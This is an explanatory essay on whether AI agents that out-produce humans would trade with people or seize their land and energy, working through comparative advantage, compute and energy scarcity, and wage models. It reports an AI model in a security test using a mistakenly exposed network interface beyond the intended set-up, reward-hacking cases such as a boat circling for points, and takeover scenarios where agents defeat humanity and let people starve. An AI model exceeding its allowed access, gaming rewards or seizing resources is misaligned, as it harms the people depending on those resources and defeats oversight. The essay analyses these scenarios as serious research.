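# Would AI agents that out-produce humans trade with them or take what they have?

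## What is the dispute about?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several of their rivals are trying to build AI agents that can do any work a person can do. Economists, lawyers and AI researchers have begun to ask what would happen if such agents could produce more than humans at every task, acted as a group, and could win a fight against humanity. Some expect the agents to trade with people. They rely on comparative advantage, the economic principle that a party that is more productive at everything can still gain by trading with a less productive one. Others expect the agents to seize the land, energy and goods that people hold, or to crowd people out without deciding to harm them.

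In this literature, an agent is a system that pursues goals by making plans and carrying them out. In their law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026), a lawyer and a philosopher, describe a system as having a goal if its actions tend to bring about some states of the world rather than others. The system need not be conscious or feel anything. Writers use "want" in the same way when they apply it to AI. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a computer system as capable as humans at any task. A superintelligence has abilities far beyond those of the best humans.

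Neither definition specifies who would win a fight, so the situation in dispute needs another term. A dominant group is a set of AI agents that act together, can out-produce humans, and could defeat them by force. Salib and Goldstein point out that copies of one system behave like a single decision-maker if they share the same goals and can coordinate, which makes it more reasonable to treat many agents as one party. They leave open how to count AI systems in general.

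### Three options, and two things to offer

A dominant group can trade with people, take from them, or leave them alone. Trade is an exchange that both sides accept. Taking, or expropriation, means deliberately seizing what someone holds without their consent or adequate payment. Leaving people alone means doing neither, but it can still harm them. Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from humans but still damages them through pollution, for example. Displacement means that people lose the resources they live on through side effects, or because richer bidders price them out, without anyone deciding to take from them.

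A reply in the discussion of *Comparative advantage and AI* on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the argument has taken place, notes that the comparative advantage theorem assumes each side can be left alone. The theorem shows that trading is at least as good as having no dealings, but not that it is better than killing the other party and keeping their things.

People have an endowment, meaning everything they hold before any trade: land, energy, materials, tools and their own labour. An important difference is that labour is available only while the person is alive, whereas a field or a power station stays useful after its owner is gone.

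Suppose a farmer owns one field and can spare some days of work, and a neighbour is both stronger and better at farming. If the neighbour hires the farmer to mend fences, the neighbour saves time worth 8 sacks of grain a year and pays 3 sacks for it, a gain of 5. The farmer gets 20 sacks a year from the field, and the neighbour would get 40 after expenses. If the neighbour rents the field for 25 sacks a year, both are better off, and the neighbour gains another 15. Trade is therefore worth 20 sacks a year to the neighbour. Seizing the field would bring in the full 40, but the neighbour would have to fight for it and would probably lose the fence-mending too, since a wage of 3 sacks will not feed anyone for a year.

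Over ten years, the neighbour would gain 200 sacks by trading or 400 by seizing the field, minus whatever the neighbour loses in the fight. Seizing the field is therefore better than trading only if the fight would lose the neighbour less than 200 sacks. If only one harvest remained, a loss of just over 20 sacks would be enough to make trading the better choice. Leaving the farmer alone earns the neighbour nothing, so it is the best choice only if trading and seizing would both lose the neighbour more than they bring in.

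The same comparison applies to a dominant group that cares only about its own goals. Taking pays better than trading when

*value of the resources in the agents' own use − cost of taking them > value of continued trade.*

Salib and Goldstein propose much the same test. In their account, AIs able to defeat humans would have reason to do so only if the expected value of disempowering people (each possible outcome weighted by its probability) exceeded the expected value of continuing to cooperate. The losses they count include weapons, the cities, factories and crops that a war ruins, the risk of defeat, and whatever the losers deliberately destroy when they see defeat coming. Nearly every argument in the dispute is about the size of the gains from disempowering people, the losses from doing so, or the gains from cooperating.

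Salib and Goldstein also noticed that trade in resources runs out. Agents who value a piece of land more than its owners do can buy it, and if fighting would wreck the land, they may do better to buy it than to seize it. Once the agents own the land, though, that reason for peace is gone. People then have only their work to sell, and their safety depends on whether the agents still have a use for it.

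### Why would the agents want more?

The comparison between trading and taking matters only if the agents have a use for what people hold. The standard argument that they would does not assume malice. Thompson gives the example of an AI whose job is to clean a factory, which it will do better if it can gather equipment and supplies. Salib and Goldstein imagine one that searches for prime numbers. It could always use more chips and electricity, because there are infinitely many primes to find. AI researchers call the general idea instrumental convergence, meaning that very different final goals favour the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources, staying switched on and becoming more capable.

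This may not hold for every goal. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans 2017) presents an economic model in which a powerful AI may do best with a limited amount of resources. If that amount is less than what is available, some is left for humans, although perhaps less than they had before.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, thinks AIs are unlikely to have such modest appetites. He argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that training will probably produce a jumble of goals, and that if more energy would always serve even one of them slightly better, the AI will keep wanting more. He adds that an AI content with "enough" might still build a successor that is not. Easygoing AIs are also not the most profitable kind, he argues,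 so a company that built one would go on to build a less easygoing one.

His main piece of evidence is a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The model had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string of text, but a fault in the test set-up kept the program from starting. The model scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had exposed by mistake, started a fresh copy of the program and made it print the string. This is good evidence that the model persists at a task, but much weaker evidence that it seeks more resources than it needs, because it used what the task required and there is no sign that it gathered more. The commercial argument has a similar gap. Customers will pay for an AI that does not give up on a hard problem, but it does not follow that they will pay for one that keeps accumulating resources after solving it.

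A large appetite would do people no harm if the agents were working on people's behalf, so most of the literature also assumes that the agents are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals humans do not want them to pursue. An AI can become misaligned without hating humans, because of the way it is trained. Developers reward behaviour that looks right rather than writing a goal into the AI, and the AI may learn a goal they did not intend. In one case that Salib and Goldstein describe, engineers trained an AI to steer a boat in a video-game race by rewarding it for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. In another, an AI learned to collect shields in a world full of monsters and kept collecting them in a world without monsters.

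Writers make different assumptions about how misaligned the agents are. Thompson's superintelligence gives human welfare zero weight. Salib and Goldstein allow for partial overlap, as with an AI that shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals. This matters for the comparison above because an agent that cares about people even a little has a reason to spare them that none of the three quantities includes. Conflict also doesn't strictly require misalignment. If two hostile groups of humans each had an AI that served them faithfully, those AIs would be in conflict with each other.

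### Better at producing, better at fighting

A party has an absolute advantage in a good when it can make the good with fewer resources than the other party needs. This advantage doesn't necessarily come with the power to take things by force. A brilliant farmer could still lose his field to a bad farmer who owned the only gun in the valley.

The models treat the ability to produce and the ability to take by force very differently. Gans borrows the idea of a "jungle" from economics, meaning an economy in which strength alone determines who holds what. Each agent owns a technology for seizing things, and an agent with a stronger technology can take everything from an agent with a weaker one. Seizing uses up no resources, and the weak cannot band together. Thompson lets his superintelligence be better than humans at both force and production, and asks what could still restrain it.

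Salib and Goldstein sort AI systems by power. Humans can reliably control a low-power system. A moderate-power system has some chance of escaping or defeating them but runs real risks if it tries, and a high-power system could reliably overpower humanity. Their case for peaceful trade is mainly about moderate power, so it concerns agents weaker than a dominant group. They argue that it also applies to more powerful systems than one might expect, but their terms are a little confused here. They define high power as the ability to overpower humanity, then say that even a superintelligence may fall short of it because human work could still be worth something to the system. Whether a system could overpower humanity is a separate question from whether it would lose something it values by doing so.

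### How the debate developed

The argument goes back at least to October 2010, when the AI researcher Ben Goertzel published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The post rejects the idea, as Goertzel summarised it, that an advanced AI built without a provably friendly design would probably become a superhuman system that does not keep humans around. In the discussion on LessWrong, one reader argued that a sufficiently clever AI would understand comparative advantage and so see the point of trading with humans. Others replied that trading with slow human partners might not be worthwhile, and that an AI able to turn people's matter into something more productive would weigh trading with people against converting them, rather than against ignoring them.

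The forum post *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* illustrates the objection with numbers. A human needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while the AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the human trades a video for two hamburgers, both gain. The human gets two hamburgers for the energy needed to make one, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the 10,000 joules that went into the human's video. The post then supposes that the human could make a hundred videos a day and that history lasts a single day, and concludes that the AI would try to seize the energy even if its chance of success were one in fifty thousand.

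That last figure is too low if such an attempt ends trade. A hundred swaps save the AI 1,000 joules, enough for 50 videos, while the human's energy is enough for 50,000. The attempt is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above one in a thousand, and any punishment for failure would raise that threshold. One in a thousand is still a very small chance, so the objection still holds, though it depends on the enormous gap in efficiency that the example assumes.

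The dispute reached a wider public in 2024. Salib and Goldstein posted their paper online that August, and the Virginia Law Review published it in 2026. Also in 2024, Yudkowsky published an essay responding to people who expect superintelligences to ignore the Earth because the solar system is so large. In it, he also disputed the reply that humanity could pay for its share of sunlight by trading. Europeans did not leave Native Americans their land in exchange for peaceful commerce, he wrote, because "Their labor wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on." In January 2025 the essayist Maxwell Tabarrok argued the opposite side on wages, and in November Thompson circulated the first version of his model.

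Tabarrok (2025), in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, is among those who expect human work to keep its value. Yudkowsky expects a dominant group to take what people hold unless it cares about them or has something to fear, a view the hamburger example also presents. Thompson expects a strong and patient AI to find it in its own interest to limit what it takes, much as a sensible autocrat taxes his subjects rather than ruining them. Salib and Goldstein hope law can prevent conflict. They argue that both sides would have more to lose from a fight if AIs could own property and enforce contracts. The people Yudkowsky was answering, many of them "effective accelerationists" who want faster AI development, think the agents will have better places than the Earth to look for resources.

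Other writers worry less about theft than about prices. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a forum essay, raises the question of how people who own no capital would survive if AI outcompeted their labour. A reader of Tabarrok's essay similarly objected that comparative advantage may guarantee a person work without guaranteeing that the work pays enough to buy food.

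## What does comparative advantage prove?

People who expect the agents to trade usually appeal to a result that the English economist David Ricardo published in 1817. In his example, as the forum post *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* recounts, England needs 220 hours of work to make one unit each of cloth and wine, while Portugal needs only 170. Portugal is better at making both goods, yet the two countries can produce more in total if each specialises and they trade.

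Yudkowsky thinks people misuse this result, but he also gives an easy example of it. The country of Freedonia takes 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania takes 10 hours for either. Per item, that comes to:

| | One hot dog | One bun | Buns given up to make one hot dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 36 minutes | 16 minutes | 2.25 |
| Sylvania | 60 minutes | 40 minutes | 1.5 |

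Freedonia is faster at making both, so it has the absolute advantage in both. The last column shows the opportunity cost of a hot dog. In the time it takes to make one, Freedonia could have baked 2.25 buns and Sylvania 1.5. Sylvania gives up fewer buns per hot dog, so it has the comparative advantage in hot dogs, and Freedonia has it in buns.

Suppose each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours (18 on hot dogs and 8 on buns) and Sylvania works 50. Now suppose Freedonia sells Sylvania 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Freedonia bakes 60 buns in 16 hours and makes its other 15 hot dogs in 9, for a total of 25 hours. Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs in 45 hours and bakes no buns. Both countries eat what they ate before and work fewer hours.

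The price in this deal is two buns per hot dog. Freedonia spends 32 minutes baking two buns and gets a hot dog that would have taken it 36 minutes, so it saves 4. Sylvania spends an hour on the hot dog and gets buns that would have taken it 80 minutes, so it saves 20. Any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns leaves both better off. Above 2.25, Freedonia would rather make its own hot dogs, and below 1.5 Sylvania would rather bake its own buns. In general, at a price of *p* buns per hot dog,

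*buyer's saving = buyer's time per hot dog − p × buyer's time per bun*

*seller's saving = p × seller's time per bun − seller's time per hot dog.*

Both savings are positive whenever *p* lies between the two opportunity costs. Only these ratios matter, so a country that is worse at everything can still be worth trading with. But if the ratios are equal, neither side gains from trade, so a partner exactly a thousand times faster at both goods would have no reason to trade.

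The gain from trade can also be tiny. If Sylvania's workers became a hundred times slower at both goods, they would still give up 1.5 buns to make a hot dog, and Freedonia would still save 4 minutes on each hot dog it bought for two buns. But 50 hours of Sylvanian work would now produce only half a hot dog, so buying it would save Freedonia 2 minutes. Comparative advantage also doesn't determine how the two sides split the gain. At a price just above 1.5 buns, Freedonia saves nearly 12 minutes per hot dog and Sylvania gains almost nothing. A dominant group that could hold out longer in a negotiation might push the price close to that level.

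### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that if two parties each keep what they have and are free to refuse a deal, there are terms on which both do at least as well as they would alone. If their opportunity costs differ and trading itself costs nothing, both can do better than they would alone.

Comparative advantage does not show that trade beats taking. Even if a dominant group had a use for human work, it might not pay for it. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* imagines a version of Ricardo's example in which the dictator of England has conquered Portugal. The dictator still does best by giving each country the work it has a comparative advantage in, but whether this is good for the Portuguese depends on what the dictator wants. Another forum post, *Comparative Advantage is Not About Trade*, applies the same reasoning to the Atlantic slave trade. Labour was worth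 more in the Americas because they had more land and fewer people to work it, and this drove both the slave trade and free immigration.

Ricardo's law shows that Europeans could have grown richer by trading peacefully with Native Americans, as *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out. Yudkowsky goes slightly too far in denying this. But the law doesn't rule out that Europeans would have grown even richer by taking the land.

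Ricardo's arithmetic also assumes that the workers will be there. In the example, Sylvania has 50 hours of labour no matter what its people earn. Yudkowsky objects to this assumption because real workers have to eat, and if they earned too little to buy enough food, they would die and their labour would be lost. The theorem also doesn't settle who gets the benefit. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* notes that a world in which people kept a few leftover tasks at a fraction of today's wages would be consistent with comparative advantage.

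### Which assumptions would AI agents strain?

The theorem assumes that each side's resources are secure. If the AI agents are dominant, that assumption holds only if something such as law, fear or the agents' own goals protects what people have.

The textbook model also ignores the time it takes to deal with the other party. In the hot dog example, Freedonia can never save more than 12 minutes on a hot dog, because Sylvania won't sell one for less than 1.5 buns. If it takes Freedonians 13 minutes to order, inspect and collect each hot dog, no price will make the trade worthwhile. AI agents could have the same problem with human workers. They would have to explain each job to someone who thinks much more slowly, wait for the result and check it for mistakes. But they could translate requests and draft contracts with very little effort, so it is hard to know in advance whether dealing with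 people would take them too long.

Finally, Freedonia has a fixed number of workers. It buys hot dogs from Sylvania to save 4 minutes on each one, because its workers have other things to do with the time. If it could create another worker for less than it pays Sylvania, it would do that instead. No country can add workers this way, but anyone with spare chips can start another copy of an AI agent. The best arguments that trade would survive are attempts to deal with this problem.

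### Could scarce computing power keep people in work?

The economics blogger Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, accepts that AI may become better than people at every task. He compares it to a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but hires the secretary anyway, because his time is limited and he earns more by making deals. AI is short of computing power rather than time. However many chips the world has, they can do only so much at once, and a human brain uses none of them.

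Smith illustrates this with a doctor. Suppose an AI can use one unit of compute to provide a medical appointment worth $1,000 or to do electrical engineering worth $2,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. If the human sees the patient and the AI does the engineering, the total is $2,200. If the AI sees the patient, the total is $1,000 plus whatever the doctor can produce in another job, which is unlikely to be much. The human doctor therefore keeps the work, even though the AI's appointment is worth five times as much.

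Technologists often tell Smith that he underestimates how cheap compute will become. He replies that cheap compute makes society richer, and a richer society wants more from AI, so the opportunity cost of using AI for its least productive tasks keeps rising. But his argument holds only if the next chip always has a much more valuable use than doing the human's job. Suppose society has so much engineering that the next unit of compute spent on it produces only $700 of value. A human doctor and an AI engineer then produce $900 together, while an AI doctor using the same compute produces $1,000 alone. The human loses the job once the value of extra engineering falls below $800.

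The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model. He calls work "bottleneck" if growth would slow without it and "supplementary" if the economy can grow without it. According to Fortune (2026), he counts energy production and scientific research as bottleneck work, and hospitality, crafts and economics as supplementary. In his model, AI takes over all the bottleneck work as compute expands, but it may leave some supplementary work to people because the compute has better uses.

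In Restrepo's model, wages approach the opportunity cost of the compute needed to replace the worker. This gives employers a reason to pay people something but limits how much they will pay. If engineers found a way to do a job with a tenth of the compute and nothing else changed, the wage for that job would fall by 90 per cent. Smith cites another model, by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages drop abruptly, though not to zero, when machines take over the last task that only humans could do.

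When Smith republished his essay in 2026, he complained that people had read it as a promise of good jobs for everyone. He had said only that such jobs were possible, and that they depended on limits that apply to AI but not to humans. Energy doesn't qualify, because people need it too. Smith concedes that if energy were the only limit on making more compute, the owners of AI might push the price of energy beyond what ordinary people could afford.

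He doubts that chip-making will become that simple. The cost of a chip factory has doubled roughly every four years while energy prices have changed little, which suggests to him that something other than energy limits chip production. This is weak evidence that compute will stay scarce, because a more expensive factory may also produce far more compute.

Smith also assumes that humans own the AI and receive its profits, and he lists AI coming to own itself as a separate worry. His argument therefore needs another step before it applies to a dominant group.

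### The AI that looks for prime numbers

Salib and Goldstein apply the same reasoning to an AI that works for its own ends. They suppose that their prime-seeking AI is better than humans at every task needed to run and maintain itself. But its chips can't look for primes while they are steering repair robots. The AI may therefore prefer to hire people to look after its servers in exchange for something it can produce with little effort, such as the formula for a vaccine.

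Whether an AI gains from hiring humans depends on which resource it is short of. Suppose a day of server maintenance would take 5 hours of chip time and 2 kilowatt-hours of electricity if the AI's robots did the work. A human technician needs no chip time, but growing their food and heating their home take 20 kilowatt-hours. If the AI is short of chips and has plenty of power, hiring the technician frees 5 hours of chip time, and the AI gains as long as providing the wage takes less chip time than that. If it is short of energy, hiring the technician wastes 18 kilowatt-hours. Salib and Goldstein warn that an AI in that position would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

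They conclude that people could keep their comparative advantage however intelligent the AI became, but only if two conditions hold. The resource that limits the AI's output must be one that human labour uses little of, and the AI must always have a much more valuable use for each extra unit of it. If so, they think people could become very rich, because an AI that valued working chips highly enough would pay a lot for their upkeep. People would also keep hiring each other for work that AI was too expensive to do, but only while they still had the land and energy to live on.

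Managing people also takes compute, which makes the resource requirement harder to meet. If the AI spent 6 hours of chip time a day instructing the technician and checking the repairs, it would do better to send a robot.

Comparative advantage gives an AI a lasting reason to hire people only if its opportunity cost stays high. An AI that searches for prime numbers easily meets this condition, because its search never ends. An AI whose only goal was to keep one factory clean would soon have chips to spare and could do its own maintenance. So the AIs with the most lasting reason to hire people are those whose goals can always use more resources, and these AIs also have the most use for everything else people own.

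### Can't the agents just make more copies?

*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith's essay, argues that comparative advantage relies on simplifying assumptions that no longer hold with strong AI. Critics most often point to the assumption of a fixed workforce. One commenter on LessWrong imagines two castaways on an island with just enough food for both. If both are human, neither has a reason to kill the other, and both gain by dividing the work. But if one is an alien that works better than the human and can split into two copies, it gains by killing the human and feeding the human's share to its copy.

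Salib and Goldstein accept that AIs can copy themselves and work in parallel. They reply that each copy needs a chip and electricity to run, so copying removes the shortage of workers but not the shortage of hardware. The island example leaves out this hardware shortage. In it, the alien's copy lives on the same food as the human, whereas an AI's copy needs chips rather than food.

This is a good reply while the agents' supply of chips is limited, but given time they could build more. They would then be limited by what chip-making requires, including energy, land, minerals and machinery, some of which people need too. If the agents became so good at making chips that only energy limited them, they would be in the position of the alien on the island. Smith sees the same danger when he says it could make economic sense to starve people to produce more AI. The shortage of chips could support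 trade for years, perhaps decades, but trade would be permanent only if the agents faced a shortage they could never overcome.

### The argument over Seb Krier's website

Many of these points came up in 2025, after Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, built a small website to illustrate comparative advantage. It divides work between ten humans and ten AIs. Even when the AIs are better at every task, the group produces the most when the humans do some of the work. On the site, the humans make craft goods and furniture and give each other therapy, while the AIs do research.

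A critic on LessWrong read the site as claiming that comparative advantage would keep people employed alongside superintelligence. The critic objected that nobody would stop at ten AIs when they could run as many as their chips allowed. The humans' tasks were also a problem, because people want furniture and therapy from each other, and neither gives an AI a reason to trade.

Others replied that Krier had been talking about human-level AGI, not superintelligence. He had also said that comparative advantage would not be enough for people to flourish and that they would need other mechanisms. The critic pointed out that the site had a section on superintelligence, and that even its AGI was a thousand times better than people at AI research. Krier's defenders were right that he had not promised safety. But an AI that much better than people at research is hardly human-level, and the site avoids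 the problem of AIs being copied by fixing their number at ten.

*If it can be done by AI, it probably will be* presents a different modelling tool, which uses estimates of what it costs humans and AIs to do each kind of task. In one scenario, employment in 2030 is 28 per cent below its baseline. Wages for simpler work come under pressure, while wages for more difficult work rise because AI creates more demand for it. By 2040, people can no longer compete at simple tasks, even though total work has grown 4.5 times. In another scenario, AI does only about a seventh of all working hours in 2030. These results follow from the costs the user enters, so they are not evidence of what will happen. But the first scenario lacks the constraint that protects human jobs in Smith's argument, because compute is not in short supply.

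The exchange continued into 2026. In a later essay, Krier described a "cyborg era" in which humans and AI do much of their work together, and argued that people keep a comparative advantage as long as a human and an AGI together do even slightly better than the AGI alone. *And once they take our jobs*, a largely admiring response, reports that Krier expects this era to last about 10 to 20 years.

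Krier's condition is really about complementarity, where one worker makes another more productive, rather than comparative advantage. Sylvania's cooks have a comparative advantage in hot dogs, but they don't make Freedonia's bakers any better at baking. A slight improvement from a human is worth having only if it exceeds the cost of employing them. *And once they take our jobs* accepts the condition for people who are "already paid for", but notes that involving slow humans in a fast process isn't cheap.

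It also asks why people would continue to benefit. Krier imagines that even superintelligent AIs would keep producing what humans asked for, such as an underwater theme park, although the AIs would prefer to build it without humans. This assumes that the AIs still work for people, which a dominant group with its own goals would not do.

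## Could human work pay for the land and energy people need?

Keeping a worker alive takes land, energy and materials that AI agents could put to other uses. The wheat field that feeds a technician could hold solar panels instead. Human work benefits the agents on balance only if it is worth more to them than what they could get by using the same resources directly.

*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* replies to Smith that economics guarantees work for people only if AIs could not make better use of anything a comfortable life requires, such as energy, living space and whatever goes into producing food. Smith answers that governments would probably stop AI from using so much energy that people starved. The reply points out that this is an argument about politics. It also assumes that governments are still in charge, but a dominant group could defeat them.

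### How high can wages go?

Suppose an AI needs *k* hours of chip time to do what a person does in one hour, and an hour of chip time costs *q*. Then

*highest hourly wage = k × q,*

because at any higher wage it would be cheaper to run the AI.

Suppose the AI needs six minutes of chip time to do an hour of human work, so *k* is 0.1. A person works eight hours a day and needs $10 a day for food, fuel and shelter. If a chip-hour costs $2, nobody will pay the person more than 20 cents an hour, or $1.60 a day, which is far less than they need. If a chip-hour costs $200, the ceiling rises to $20 an hour, or $160 a day, and the person can live well. To earn $10 a day, the person needs work that takes the AI at least 37.5 minutes of chip time per human hour when a chip-hour costs $2, but only 22.5 seconds when it costs $200.

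Restrepo derives the same ceiling in his model and adds that people should choose the work that saves the most compute. If an AI would need half an hour of chip time to do an hour of plumbing but only one minute to do an hour of bookkeeping, someone who can do both should be a plumber. People in supplementary jobs that AI never takes over earn less than the ceiling, because so many people compete for these jobs that wages stay too low to make automation worthwhile.

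The ceiling is even lower if people make more mistakes than AI. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* gives the example of a delivery van, which nobody would let a person drive if AI drove much more safely. If a human driver's extra accidents cost $3 an hour and the ceiling is $2, the driver isn't worth employing even for free.

Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* discusses an exception it calls "human-intrinsic" goods. People go to concerts partly to hear human musicians, so no amount of chip time can replace the musicians and the ceiling doesn't apply. But this helps people trade with a dominant group of agents only if those agents also want to hear human musicians.

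### What if the agents are short of energy?

The price of a chip-hour covers both the hardware and the electricity it uses. If electricity pushes the price up, food will become expensive too, because solar panels can use the same land as crops.

In the extreme case, energy is the only thing the agents are short of. Chips, panels and robots cost almost nothing, any field can hold panels, and the agents always have a use for more electricity. If people also work as well as AI and need no supervision, prices no longer matter, only whether feeding a person takes more energy than having an AI do the same work.

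A person eats a little over 2,000 kilocalories of food a day, or about 2.4 kilowatt-hours (kWh). Crops that turn 1 per cent of sunlight into food need 240 kWh of sunlight to produce that much. Solar panels that are 20 per cent efficient would turn the same sunlight into 48 kWh of electricity. So a day's work covers the worker's food only if an AI would need more than 48 kWh to do the same work.

The figure for crops is generous. A good American maize field yields about 11 tonnes a hectare in a year, which is only about 0.3 per cent of the energy in the sunlight that falls on it. But the figure for panels is generous too. Solar farms leave gaps between the rows, so they turn perhaps 8 per cent of the light falling on the whole site into electricity. The two corrections nearly cancel out:

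| How the food is grown | How the agents would use the light | Electricity given up per day of food |
|---|---|---|
| Crops at 1% | Panels at 20% | 48 kWh |
| Crops at 0.3% | Panels at 20% | 160 kWh |
| Crops at 1% | Solar farm at 8% | 19 kWh |
| Crops at 0.3% | Solar farm at 8% | 64 kWh |
| Made from electricity at 20% efficiency | Any source | 12 kWh |

The last row assumes that someone learns to make food from electricity without growing crops, which would greatly reduce the resources needed to support a person. Other corrections increase those needs. People who work five days a week also eat on the other two, which raises the energy needed per working day from 48 kWh to 67 kWh. If people work for only half their lives, the figure doubles to 134 kWh. These figures exclude heating, clothes and clean water.

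The other side of the comparison, the energy chips would need to match a human brain, is much less certain. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs between 10 quadrillion and 1,000 quadrillion operations per second (a quadrillion is a million billion). Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about one quadrillion and draws roughly a kilowatt, including its share of the server and cooling. Matching the low estimate for eight hours would take ten chips and 80 kWh, and matching the high one would take 8,000 kWh. Both are more than 48 kWh, so agents with chips like these would do better to feed people than to cover their fields with solar panels.

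But an AI may not need as many operations as a brain. A pocket calculator uses almost no power to do in an instant sums that would take a person all morning. If an AI could do the day's work on a single H100, it would need only 8 kWh, and people could not compete. They probably could not compete at heavy physical work either. A person can sustain about 75 watts of mechanical power, or 0.6 kWh over eight hours. A robot that turned only a tenth of its electricity into useful work would need 6 kWh to do the same, plus the energy for its computing.

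Chips are also becoming more efficient. Even on the high estimate of what a brain does, AI would need less energy than a human worker if chips became more than about 170 times as efficient as the H100. If efficiency doubled every two and a half years, that would take about 18 years. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) expects AI to outcompete human workers eventually. He argues that even on hardware no more energy-efficient than biology, an AI would get more done per unit of energy because it would not get tired or lazy and would have a better memory. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so hardware that matched its efficiency could think for eight hours on 0.16 kWh, 1/300 of the 48 kWh the agents would need to feed the worker.

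A price of $200 per chip-hour can therefore make people rich or starve them, depending on whether chips or energy are scarce. Suppose an H100 costs $1.90 an hour to hire, plus 10 cents for electricity. If a shortage of chips raises the total to $200, the worker in the first example earns up to $160 a day and food costs about what it did before. If a shortage of energy raises the total to $200, the worker still earns at most $160 a day, but the sunlight needed to grow that day's food is worth over $9,000 to the agents.

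### Why do the economic models disagree?

The models differ mainly in how the value of a chip-hour changes as the number of chips grows. In Restrepo's model, compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Once AI can do all the bottleneck work, each extra chip-hour adds the same amount to output however many chips there are. The wage ceiling then stays fixed, and workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI.

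Restrepo proves this by imagining a zone without AGI. Suppose 1% of workers move there and work exactly as people did before AGI. They would produce as much as they used to earn. If markets already organise production as well as possible, this move cannot raise total output, so these workers must produce at least that much outside the zone. They earn what they produce, so their wages cannot have fallen.

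The proof fails if production needs land, because the zone would have to compete with AI for it. Restrepo thinks this matters less than it seems, since AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that even without this expansion, wages and rents combined would rise, and that people own the land. But this would do little for people who own no land, or who cannot stop a dominant group from taking theirs.

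In the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin suggest that Restrepo's paper may formalize the claim that an AGI would keep humans around because its own time always has other uses. The paper formalizes at most half of that claim, because everyone in its model buys and sells in competitive markets and nobody can take what others have.

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, has spent years studying economies in which something besides compute is in fixed supply. He and the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz model machine labour as a perfect substitute for human labour. In their model, adding machines lowers wages at first because each worker has less equipment to use. Wages recover if people can build equipment as fast as they build machines. But if production also needs something nobody can make more of, such as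 land, wages fall permanently and landowners keep the gains. Korinek and Stiglitz also consider machines that work for themselves. The Darden School of Business's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* recounts that such machines would control more and more of the scarce resources and push most people below subsistence.

*Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) treats machines as economic actors in the same sense as people. Both supply labour and use up resources to maintain themselves and increase their numbers. The title refers to Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued in 1798 that population grows until resources run short. The outcome in this model depends on how much work each side does per unit of resources it consumes, which the energy calculation above was meant to measure.

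People need to do more than match the machines on this measure. Suppose land and other fixed resources account for a fifth of output and the machines own all of them. The machines can use the rents to run more machines than wages alone would support, and the extra labour pushes wages down. In Korinek's equations, people living only on wages can then maintain their numbers only if they do at least 25 per cent more work per unit of resources than the machines.

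Korinek shows that if the machines' productivity keeps growing, human wages and the human population both shrink towards zero unless one of three conditions holds. The first is that people own everything, including the machines. The second is that human labour is essential to something the machines cannot do without. The third is that the machines have no use for any of the fixed resources that go into producing what people consume. The first condition may fail because a dominant group of agents could refuse to be owned. The second fails if agents can do all human work, since they would not strictly need people for anything. The third fails because the machines need land and energy, which people also need, even though their use of chips would not compete with human consumption.

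The machines would not need human customers either. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek (2018) concludes that an economy run by machines for machines is possible. He suggests guaranteeing people a subsistence income or reserving some resources for them. Both proposals depend on someone being able to enforce them.

Barnett uses a standard production formula to work out how much damage a fixed resource could do:

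*output = A × labour^a × capital^b × land^c*

*A* is the level of technology, and *a*, *b* and *c* are the shares of income that go to labour, capital and land, which add up to 1. AGI counts as labour, and wages equal what one more worker adds to output. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of *n* while land and technology stay the same, wages fall by a factor of *n* to the power *c*.

The size of land's share therefore matters a lot. If it is 5 per cent, a thousandfold increase in labour and capital lowers wages by only 29 per cent, and technology has to improve by about 41 per cent to make up for it. If it is 30 per cent, wages fall by 87 per cent. Wages would fall slowly if the share were small, but the formula assumes that the share never changes. If the agents found it hard to do without land, its share would rise as everything else became plentiful, and wages would fall faster.

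In the short run, a shortage of equipment other than computers could hurt more. Barnett notes that the world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be an enormous task. If labour receives 60 per cent of income and the supply of labour grows a thousandfold while capital and land stay fixed, wages fall by 94 per cent.

Barnett thinks new technology may well outpace these losses for many years but must eventually run into physical limits. Productivity growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by a number with about 130 digits, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology reaches those limits, he thinks wages would fall towards the energy cost of running an AGI, which could be far less than a person needs. He puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about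 one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These odds are his own guesses and don't come from the formula. The argument from physical limits gives little reason to expect a fall within 20 years, so the shorter forecast depends mostly on how quickly AGIs multiply compared with everything else.

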